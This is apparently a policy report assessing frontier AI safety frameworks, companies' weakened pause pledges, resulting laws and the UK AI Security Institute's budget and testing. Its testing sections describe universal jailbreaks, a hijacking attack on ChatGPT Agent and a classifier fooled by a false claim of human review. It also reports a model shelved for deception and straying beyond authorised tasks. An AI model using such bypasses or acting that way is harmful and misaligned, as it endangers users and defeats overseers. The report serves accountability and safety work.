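Researchers at the non-profit SaferAI graded the twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four dimensions, each with equal weight:

- risk identification: how the company looks for dangers, including ones that nobody has described yet
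- risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it will accept and how it will measure that risk
- risk treatment: which safeguards it will use and how it will check that they work
- risk governance: who makes the decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the result

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI had helped write, came third at 24%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%.

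These scores are low, but they are measured against a demanding standard drawn from aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. Still, a company that copied the best provision on each criterion from the other frameworks would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could evidently have promised more than they did.

SaferAI's criteria were much more detailed than the Seoul commitments, so a company could score low without breaking its promise. But the signatories had agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They typically used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without specifying what they meant.

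Vague wording makes a breach very hard to prove. Suppose a company promises to cancel a release if novices using its model complete more than half the steps of a laboratory test related to biological weapons. If they complete 60% and the company releases the model anyway, it has clearly broken its promise. If it had promised only that it "may consider" cancelling when the risk was severe, it could release the model after the same result and say it had considered cancelling. SaferAI found such discretionary wording in most frameworks, including in the passages on pausing development.

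Outsiders would also need to see the evidence, but none of the twelve companies commits to letting outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. Seven scored zero on internal audit, so they may have nobody whose job is to notice a breach.

Companies can reasonably argue for some of this flexibility, because the science of testing is young and a precise threshold could turn out to be wrong. SaferAI accepts that discretion may be pragmatic but concludes that the frameworks currently work better as internal planning tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

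### Whether companies follow their frameworks

The public evidence on whether companies kept their promises consists of a few cases. In one of the clearest, Anthropic added stronger protections against theft and misuse when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the relevant danger threshold, though it had not established that it had. Anthropic could have resolved the doubt in its own favour and released the model with weaker safeguards.

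xAI's conduct two months later was very different. It released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to share its evaluation results. SaferAI also points out that Grok 4's abilities in cybersecurity tests exceeded thresholds in the draft framework from February. When xAI released the final framework in August, those thresholds were gone. A draft is not a promise, but this shows how a company can avoid breaching a rule by removing it.

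The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is harder to judge. Google published the model card three weeks after the March 2025 release, so at worst it kept its promise late. The British lawmakers argued that deployment begins when the public can first use a model, which would make the card late. If a preview doesn't count as deployment, the card was on time. Nobody had the authority to decide which definition applied.

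It is also unclear whether the promises cover models that a company uses internally before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before deployment, but OpenAI could argue that internal use is not deployment. OpenAI was the only one of the nine companies to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, so the others may have done the same or worse.

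### Promises that companies have since changed

The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons. Many have done so, and the most important changes concern what a company will do if it cannot make a model safe enough. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute campaigns for strict regulation, but seven outside experts assign the grades in its index.

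The table compares the panel's 2026 grades for safety frameworks with SaferAI's scores, most of which are for earlier versions. It also lists the main changes that the panel and SaferAI identified.

| Company | SaferAI score | Future of Life Institute grade | Weaker | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | No promise to pause unless competitors do too | Outside reviews of its risk reports |
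| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | Can adjust requirements in response to competitors | Fuller text |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | Pause commitments in effect void; vaguer thresholds | Covers manipulation, misalignment and internal use |
| Meta | 21% | C− | Weaker pause commitment | More detail on how it identifies risks |
| xAI | 16% | D | "Would" became "may" in several places | Fuller text |

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. METR's *Published company policies* lists that version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy as 3.0, and Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. It dropped the promise because of a collective action problem, in which a company that stops alone takes the loss while its competitors carry on and the danger remains.

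Anthropic explained its reasoning at length, as the Seoul text requires. But the Seoul signatories had also committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, with no exception for cases where competitors went ahead. The new policy is hard to reconcile with that commitment.

Google DeepMind and xAI gave outsiders much less information to judge them by. SaferAI found no clear justification for several changes that made their frameworks less specific. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI that substantially accelerates AI research compared with the rate in 2020–2024, and gave a doubling as an example. Outsiders could at least have tried to check that threshold, but the next version referred only to "historical rates".

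Several companies now let themselves consider competitors' conduct when setting their own standards. This is understandable, but if each company's standards depend on the others', one company relaxing its rules can give all the rest a reason to follow. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support one. In each case, this support depended on several companies in several countries, including the US and China, stopping together on terms that each could verify, and no company offered to pause first. Only governments could realistically arrange such a pause, and according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the voluntary system is eroding before governments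 have put a durable alternative in place.

### Whether the pledges made the difference

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. The idea came from METR, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI published a test version of its own that December, and Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, a few days before the summit.

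The Seoul commitments cannot have caused these three companies to write their first frameworks. The governments may have modelled them on what the companies were already doing. This matters because the three include the two highest scorers in SaferAI's study, and Anthropic's precautions with Claude Opus 4 came from a policy that predates Seoul.

That leaves 17 signatories that still had to write a framework, and nine of them did. So the pledge prompted at most 53% of them to write one. The true share is probably lower, since Microsoft or Amazon, for example, might have written one even without a summit because their competitors had.

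Some evidence suggests that the pledge had an effect. xAI issued its draft in February 2025, the month of the deadline, and METR (2025) describes the documents from IBM and Samsung as responses to the Seoul commitments. But IBM and Samsung seem to have written something because of the pledge without delivering what they had promised.

A comparison with companies that did not sign would help, but few are suitable. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments and have no frameworks. The three Chinese companies that did sign have none either, so signing made no visible difference among these five developers. It may have mattered more in countries where the press and legislators were paying attention.

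The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. A company that improved its framework in 2026 may therefore have been responding more to regulators than to a promise it made in Seoul.

The White House results raise the same difficulty. The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were closer to the commitments. If they are right, the high scores partly reflect which companies were willing to sign early. To isolate the effect of signing, researchers would need to know what each company was doing beforehand, but the White House did not ask the companies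 to record this.

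## Whether pledges have led to binding rules

In May 2024, sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. By late 2026, such frameworks were part of the law in the EU and California, with New York and Illinois due to follow in January 2027. Defenders of the pledges can argue that they were a step towards regulation, in which companies try something voluntarily and legislators then require it of everyone.

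The dates are consistent with that account, but a law can follow a pledge without being influenced by it. Better evidence would be wording that lawmakers took from the pledge, or a drafter's statement that it influenced them. There is some evidence of this kind for the EU and a little less for California. New York and Illinois seem to have followed California rather than the Seoul pledge.

### The EU code of practice

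The Seoul pledges did not lead to the AI Act itself. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and EU governments gave their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the companies' promises were announced. The approved text already required developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

The Act left the details to a code of practice, where the pledges could have made a difference. Companies don't have to sign the code, but they must meet the underlying duties in the Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

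The Act required the code's drafters to take account of "international approaches". In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they gave the work of AI safety institutes as an example. They also asked companies to identify a level of risk that "would be considered intolerable absent appropriate safeguards". The Seoul signatories had promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The wording is closely similar, although British safety regulators had used "intolerable" in this sense for decades.

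The final code has a firmer link to the summits. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) tells companies to consider information from bodies such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, if the EU AI Office has endorsed them for this purpose. That network came out of the Seoul summit. Yoshua Bengio, chair of the scientific report that began at Bletchley, also led one of the code's drafting groups.

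Prović (2025), an AI Office official writing in a personal capacity, supports the stepping-stone view in *From Code to Compliance*, arguing that the code gives legal weight to norms that governments and companies had already accepted, including at Seoul. But Prović also lists the G7's principles and British and American guidance, so Seoul was one influence among several. The drafters may also have learned about frameworks directly from the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had written theirs before Seoul, and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) cites "industry best practice" as a source.

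### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it.

The legislature gave its reasons for the law in findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. It found that major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of frameworks as an industry best practice, but that some were not reporting enough. Voluntary conduct therefore influenced the law. However, the findings describe what companies did rather than what they had promised, and they do not mention Seoul.

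In a press release titled *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, wrote that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments" by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. His staff didn't specify whether they meant the 2023 White House commitments, the Seoul ones, or both. Encode AI, a campaign group that co-sponsored the bill, made the same claim.

Supporters had a tactical reason to say this. A bill looks modest if it only requires companies to do what they have already promised, and the companies look bad if they oppose it. A pledge can help a bill pass even if it did not inspire the bill.

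The drafting record suggests that SB 53 came mainly from sources other than the Seoul pledges. Wiener had introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. It would have required safety protocols and outside audits, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Newsom vetoed it that September and appointed a group of experts to suggest an alternative. Wiener introduced SB 53 at a hearing by recalling the veto and the experts' work, according to a CalMatters transcript. The bill drew on SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the experts' report, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

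The committee also says that, to satisfy opponents, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The final law doesn't set a standard that a framework must meet.

The table compares the companies' promises at Seoul with the corresponding rules.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
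| Framework | Publish it | Give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days | Publish it and comply with it |
| Changes to the framework | Publish the reasons | Record what changed and why | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days |
| A model that is too dangerous | Do not develop or deploy it | Add safeguards and reassess the risk | No direct ban; the company's own framework applies |
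| Checking compliance | No outside body | Companies review their own compliance at least yearly; the AI Office can investigate | No routine checks; whistleblowers have legal protection |
| Maximum fine | None | 3% of worldwide turnover, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation |

California turned the promise to publish a framework into law, but not the promise to hold back a dangerous model. A company can still weaken its framework if it explains why. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, adds that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that it is also unclear what would count as a violation. The vague wording that makes voluntary frameworks hard to enforce could make legally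 required ones hard to enforce in court.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and said it built on California's law, SB 53. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same revenue threshold as SB 53 but requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*).

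Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is stricter in another way because it requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. This is the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audit requirement goes beyond anything the companies promised in Seoul, and California's legislators had removed a similar rule.

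Both states acted after the Seoul pledge, and that timing is their only connection to it. If the pledge influenced them at all, it probably did so through California.

### Britain's missing bill

The UK, which hosted the first summit and co-hosted the second, still has no law on frontier AI. In May 2024, Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Politico had reported in April that three of the four major developers that agreed at Bletchley to pre-deployment testing had not yet given AISI the promised access.

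Labour won power in July 2024 on a promise of binding rules. That November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that a bill would make the companies' voluntary agreements legally binding. The stepping-stone theory was now government policy. Ministers then repeatedly delayed the bill.

Pressure for a law grew in 2026. In a September letter for the House of Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough, whether ministers were considering "additional statutory requirements", and what rules there were for reporting incidents like the hacking of Hugging Face. Breese describes later reports of AI agents attacking government bodies in Australia, the US and Canada.

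Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had not joined the Finnish-led call in September, responded with plans for another international text. After a cyberattack on Britain's welfare department, he warned MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). But he indicated that agreement on international principles should come before the British AI bill that a parliamentary committee had called for in September (Business Quarter, 2026, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*).

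This gives some support to critics who say that pledges delay laws, since a government is now giving a future pledge as a reason to wait. But Britain might not have legislated even without the pledge, because ministers also had a long dispute over AI and copyright to settle and may have wanted to avoid annoying Washington.

The EU and California were both working on legislation before the Seoul summit, and both finished it. Britain started with pledges and has not followed them with a law. These few cases can't settle the question, but in them a legislature's earlier plans predicted its actions better than its government's enthusiasm for summits did.

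### The American intervention of June 2026

In June 2026, the US government took stronger action against a frontier developer than any of the pledges had called for. An executive order that month proposed a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly ruled out a licensing requirement.

On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the US now has a licensing system in practice, whatever the order says.

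The government used powers it already had under domestic law against a company based in the US. It was not acting on an international pledge and did not need another country's agreement. The only text in the summit series that the Trump administration had signed was the New Delhi Declaration, which doesn't mention frontier AI.

A government with legal authority over the leading developers can act quickly if it wants to. Most governments have less power because the developers are based abroad. They can restrict sales in their own markets, but they would need American cooperation to stop a model from being developed or released elsewhere. International agreements may therefore matter more to Finland or Britain than to the US.

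The episode is also a poor template for binding regulation, because a company can be forced to withdraw a model without knowing in advance what would have made it acceptable. Developers can read SB 53 to find out what they must do, but The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework.

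### What research on treaties has found

AI pledges are too recent for a good statistical study of their effects, but political scientists have studied treaties for decades. Their main difficulty is selection, because governments tend to join agreements that suit them.

Governments that sign an AI pledge may pass more safety laws than those that don't, even if the pledge changes nothing. For example, eight of ten signatories might later pass a safety law, compared with two of ten non-signatories, but all eight might have drafted their laws before signing.

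In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom applied this reasoning to the finding that states comply with most treaties. They argued that many treaties are shallow, meaning they require states to do little more than they would have done anyway. Such treaties are easy to comply with and need little enforcement. A deeper treaty gives each state more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger penalties. High compliance may therefore be a sign that the parties agreed to very little.

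Jana von Stein examined the selection problem in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). Members of the International Monetary Fund can accept a legal duty, under Article VIII of its rules, not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Beth Simmons had found that countries that accepted the duty were less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein modelled the decision to accept it together with countries' later behaviour, and found that the duty itself had little effect. Accepting it was mostly a sign that a country was already willing and able to keep its payments free. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year by comparing signatories with similar countries that had not signed, and still found an effect. The answer appears to depend a good deal on how researchers correct for selection.

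*International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest review. It found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties and pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security mostly did not. Of the features that negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to make treaties in these areas more effective.

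These findings are discouraging for AI declarations, which have no enforcement. But Hoffman and colleagues found that successful treaties worked mainly through social pressure and shared norms, not through slow legal processes. Non-binding texts can use those methods too. The review's findings are also averages, and a few treaties have done much better.

### The ozone agreements

Ozone protection is the usual example of a weak agreement that led to a strong one. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments agreed to cooperate on research into ozone loss and to take "appropriate measures", but set no limits on the chemicals responsible. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve their use of the main ones, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), over about a decade. Later amendments turned the cuts into a ban. Countries have since phased out about 99% of the controlled chemicals,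 and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040.

Like the Bletchley Declaration, the Vienna Convention emphasized shared science and set no limits, but it was a legally binding treaty. The delegates also passed a resolution to negotiate a protocol on CFCs, by 1987 if possible, and they met that target. The Seoul summit made a similar plan for proposals on risk thresholds, but it produced no result in Paris.

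Members of the Montreal Protocol also banned CFC imports from countries that stayed out, a penalty those countries would notice. They later set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. Any comparable AI agreement would need a way to penalize countries that stay out, perhaps by restricting their access to markets or advanced chips.

Even in this case, some of the countries that agreed to cut CFCs might have done so anyway. The US banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978, long before either agreement. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that many countries' early cuts went further than the protocol required, and were consistent with what they would have done in their own interest. Their argument applies much less to the later phase-out, which included many countries that had not been cutting their use.

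### Finland and the landmine ban

A binding agreement may not last either. Finland joined the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, in 2012 and destroyed more than a million mines. In June 2025, its parliament voted to leave because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined. The withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, argues that Finland's policies on landmines and AI face the same difficulty. Finland left the landmine ban because a dangerous neighbour was outside it. Governments that accept limits on AI may eventually say the same about the US or China, neither of which signed Finnish President Alexander Stubb's call to keep frontier AI under human control. Zaghloul also notes the awkward timing. In October 2026 the Finnish army was gathering information to buy a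 million new mines for about €100 million. Nine days after an officer announced this, Stubb and Norway's prime minister held a virtual meeting on AI control with leaders from 29 countries.

The comparison has limits, since Finland's allies do not threaten it with their AI models as Russia threatens it with an army. The landmine ban also had an effect while it applied to Finland. Finland gave up weapons that many of its officers wanted to keep, and to get them back it needed a parliamentary vote and six months' notice to other members. The AI companies that weakened their promises to pause only had to publish new versions of their frameworks.

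## What the money has bought and what it has changed

Britain has no law on frontier AI, so the case for its spending on AI safety depends mostly on AISI, the institute it launched at Bletchley. A programme's inputs are what it spends, its outputs are what it produces, and its outcomes are what changes as a result. For example, an AISI test of a model is an output, and if the developer then repairs a fault it would otherwise have missed, the repair is an outcome.

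AISI's total budget and main products are public. There is good evidence that developers have fixed faults after government tests, although most of it comes from the developers. Much less is known about whether testing has ever held back a dangerous model, or how much of the money pays for policy work.

### AISI's budget

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the parent department of the AI Security Institute (AISI) until July 2026, spent £27.7 million on the two-day Bletchley summit. That is 42% of AISI's £66 million annual budget, though the comparison is approximate because the summit took place in 2023–24 and the budget figure is more recent.

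AISI accounts for a small part of government spending on science and technology. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) says that the department and its public bodies spent £15.5 billion in 2025–26. AISI's £66 million is about 0.43% of that, and less than half of the £152 million that went to ARIA, the research funder that Matt Clifford chaired. It is a little under £1 a year for each person in the UK.

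The companies whose models AISI tests have far more money than it does. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* quotes an estimate by the Liberal Democrat peer Mike Dixon that the leading companies are spending about £500 billion on AI this year. If that is right, they spend roughly £7,600 for every £1 AISI has. Testing a model costs much less than building one, but AISI has to compete with these companies for staff.

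The government had not planned for AISI to grow much. DSIT set aside £240 million for the institute over the four years from 2026–27. That averages £60 million a year, slightly less than AISI's stated budget, unless AISI also receives money from elsewhere. In October 2026 the chancellor announced another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If that money covers the same four years, the average rises to £90 million a year, 36% more than the stated budget. The increase followed a summer of serious AI incidents, so a heavier workload explains it at least as well as the theory that bureaus seek growth for its own sake.

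Larger figures in government announcements can mislead. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes another £500 million for testing frontier AI, improving cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. AISI's £120 million is only 24% of that. The Treasury's package also includes £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the public contribution. Those credits may be useful, but they make a public safety body partly dependent on two companies that AISI tests.

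AISI can probably use more resources than the £66 million, because it also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which it shares with other researchers.

### How many people do policy work

AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff but publishes no figure for its policy, strategy and operations teams. In the annual report, DSIT's most senior official, Emran Mian, also mentions only the technical staff. The missing figure is the one most needed to support or rebut the complaint about "idle policy work".

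The budget doesn't show how many policy staff AISI has either. Dividing £66 million by 100 technical staff gives £660,000 each, far more than civil service pay. The rest must cover things like computing, research grants and other employees, but AISI does not say how much goes to each, so the published figures are consistent with a policy team of ten or of 80.

Even a full headcount would need careful interpretation, because staff counted as non-technical do not all work on policy. For example, a job advertisement from the AI Security Institute places a workplace technology engineer in the Talent and Operations directorate. A laboratory that handles unreleased models needs such people to keep its computers secure.

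The government has also not been fully open about the cost of AISI's events. In September 2024 someone asked for the budget and guest list of the institute's invitation-only conference in San Francisco, and whether public money would pay for guests' travel. DSIT's *FOI2024-00412* (2024) records that the department disclosed only part of this information. The department may have had good reasons to withhold some of it, such as the guests' privacy, but such refusals make it harder for AISI to answer critics who suspect that it spends too much on meetings.

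### What AISI has produced

AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by the end of 2025, according to *Our 2025 year in review* by Adam Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director. DSIT's report for the year to March 2026 gives the same figure, so the pace of testing after 2025 is unclear.

If AISI spent £66 million in each of its first two years of testing, it spent about £4.4 million per model tested. This overstates the cost of testing each one, because the budget also pays for research, software and advice. The figure is too crude to compare with a non-profit tester's costs, but AISI has not published a better one.

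The institute released its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, drawing on those two years of tests. It found that models were improving rapidly in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and software engineering, and that developers' safeguards were improving too. A tester that has examined many companies' models in the same way can compare them better than a company reporting results for its own model.

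One of the AI Security Institute's more useful findings is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls, lag behind the leading closed models in cyber tests. For most of 2025, the best open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind. The institute later found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were only 4 to 7 months behind. This gap gives ministers a rough idea of how long the safeguards on a closed model can delay the spread of a new hacking ability.

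AISI also gives away software. Beaumont says companies, academics and other governments use its testing tool, Inspect. Later tools cover cyber tests and methods for controlling AI agents. The benefit is hard to price, but a university that uses Inspect does not have to pay programmers to build the same thing.

The institute supports outside researchers with more than £15 million in grants. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in March 2026 that one scheme, the Alignment Project, would distribute up to £27 million for research into making AI systems behave as intended (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). A consortium funds that project, so not all of the £27 million is AISI's money. AISI's own researchers published a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants in the journal *Science*.

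Beaumont's list of achievements includes an exercise with the security company Gray Swan that identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. That number measures output. Readers could better judge the outcomes if AISI had also reported how many of the vulnerabilities were serious and how many the developers fixed.

These products show that AISI is doing work, but not whether that work has made anyone safer, because a government can pay for excellent research that nobody acts on.

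### What a pre-deployment test involves

Testers usually want to know what a model could do without its safeguards and how hard those safeguards are to get past. They need a different version of the model for each question.

A developer may give testers a "helpful-only" version of a model, which answers requests that the public version would refuse, so that they can measure its dangerous abilities. In a cyber test, the AI Security Institute (AISI) then puts the model in a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. The model might have to find a protected piece of data by itself over many steps. Testers repeat the exercise because a model may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. AISI describes a recent exercise that involved seven models, two ranges and 122 runs.

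A partial result can be as informative as a success. In AISI's seven-step simulation Cooling Tower, a model attacks an industrial control system. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed it, as had every earlier model. But GPT-5.5 got stuck on the ordinary office computers that an attacker must get through first, so its failure is little evidence of whether it could have attacked the industrial equipment itself.

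To safeguard a model, developers typically train it to refuse dangerous requests, monitor conversations with separate programs called classifiers, and ban users who keep trying. Testers look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a wide range of forbidden requests past these defences. When they find one, the developer tries to block it, and the testers start again.

AISI went through this cycle with OpenAI between May and August 2025, while the company prepared GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. The teams met about once a week. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes unusually deep access, including to prototypes of the safeguards and the reasoning of the programs that monitored the model. OpenAI also switched off some defences so that the testers could examine others separately. By the end, AISI could still find universal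 jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off so many alarms that a real attacker would probably have been banned first.

Anthropic gave government testers similar help by showing them the score its classifiers assigned to each message, so they knew whether an attack was getting closer to success even when it failed. Such a test takes weeks of cooperation, and the developer controls most of what the testers see.

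### Faults that developers have fixed

One of the best-documented cases comes from the US testing body, CAISI, which found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other defences blocked them. They then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, in which hidden instructions trick an AI agent into working for someone else. The combined attack worked about half the time, and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

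OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had received early access to the product, but testing before release missed the flaws. CAISI's testers found them in the public version, after users had already been exposed.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the effects of government testing in similar detail. Testers could get past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content, a weakness Anthropic then patched. A more sophisticated jailbreak disguised harmful conversations so well that the company restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack.

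| Fault | Who found it | What the developer did | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws that let an attacker take over a ChatGPT Agent session | CAISI | Fixed them within one business day | OpenAI |
| More than a dozen weaknesses in safeguards against biological misuse | AISI | Changed the product, its enforcement or its classifiers in response to some | OpenAI |
| A false claim of human review fooled a classifier | CAISI and AISI testers | Patched the weakness | Anthropic |
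| A jailbreak disguised harmful conversations | CAISI and AISI testers | Redesigned the safeguards | Anthropic |
| A universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards | AISI, in six hours | Updated the safeguards; AISI could not verify the final version | The Decoder |

Most of these reports come from interested parties. A company that cooperates with voluntary testing may hope to avoid compulsory testing, so it has a reason to praise the arrangement. Ministers want to show that their institute works. Narayan told Parliament that AISI had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities that developers fixed before release, but did not give the number. NIST, the US parent agency of CAISI, refers readers to the two companies' accounts for evidence of improvements.

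Still, the accounts are credible on the central point, because OpenAI and Anthropic both described specific weaknesses in products they sell and had little reason to invent them. The details also make it plausible that the testers contributed something. CAISI's attack required knowledge of both ordinary software security and AI agents, and its testers kept going after the flaws had looked harmless.

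It is harder to know what would have happened without them. OpenAI says its wider testing of biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours and involved other outside partners. Anthropic also pays members of the public who find vulnerabilities. Someone else might have found some of the faults anyway, though perhaps after a criminal had used them.

The testers' special access also makes the number of faults a poor guide to how many attacks AISI prevented. OpenAI had turned off its system for banning accounts, and AISI knew how the safeguards worked. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the failures would have been much harder for an ordinary attacker to find. Fixing them was still sensible, since an attacker might steal the same information.

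Developers have changed widely used products because of AISI's work, so Geoff Mulgan's claim that the institute has had "little real-world impact" is too strong if it means that developers ignore it. The claim is more defensible if "impact" means fewer people harmed, since nobody has shown that a particular fix stopped a particular attack.

None of these accounts describes a developer delaying or cancelling a release because of a fault AISI or CAISI found. The nearest case is GPT-5.6, whose first release OpenAI limited at the US government's request. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the company showed officials its plans and the models' capabilities before the June launch. Government scrutiny slowed that release, but it is unclear whether a test result was the reason.

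### What testing has not prevented

In 2026, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons that AISI's analysis of models before release "did not prevent Grok's production of over 3 million sexualised images", according to Westminster Brief. Grok is xAI's chatbot. Dodds asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Narayan replied that some of the images were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law.

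Dodds's point is good evidence against the claim that AISI guarantees safe AI in general, but weaker evidence that the institute does its own job badly. AISI concentrates on serious security risks, which include child sexual abuse but not most kinds of sexualised image. Neither Dodds nor Narayan told MPs whether AISI had tested Grok for this problem or warned xAI about it. Even if AISI had given a perfect warning, xAI would still have decided what to do.

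Ministers dealt with this harm mainly through the law. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, wrote in DSIT's annual report that the government was criminalising intimate image abuse and banning "nudification" apps, which create fake nude pictures of real people. The case supports the view that testing cannot replace regulation.

AISI also depends on companies' goodwill, which limits what it can check, as became clear when it lost access to new models in September 2026. The same weakness was less obvious with GPT-5.5. AISI found a serious fault and OpenAI changed the safeguards, but AISI could not confirm that the final version worked. A regulator with legal powers could have required another test.

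Companies can also restrict what other evaluators publish. Liam Byrne, another Labour MP, told Prime Minister Andy Burnham in November 2026 that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Byrne asked whether the companies would accept the government's principles. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham replied that people in the companies, including Anthropic, were worried themselves and thought intervention was needed. He did not say whether they would accept closer inspection.

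In the clearest recent case of a company holding back a model, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. It had planned to release the model in October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

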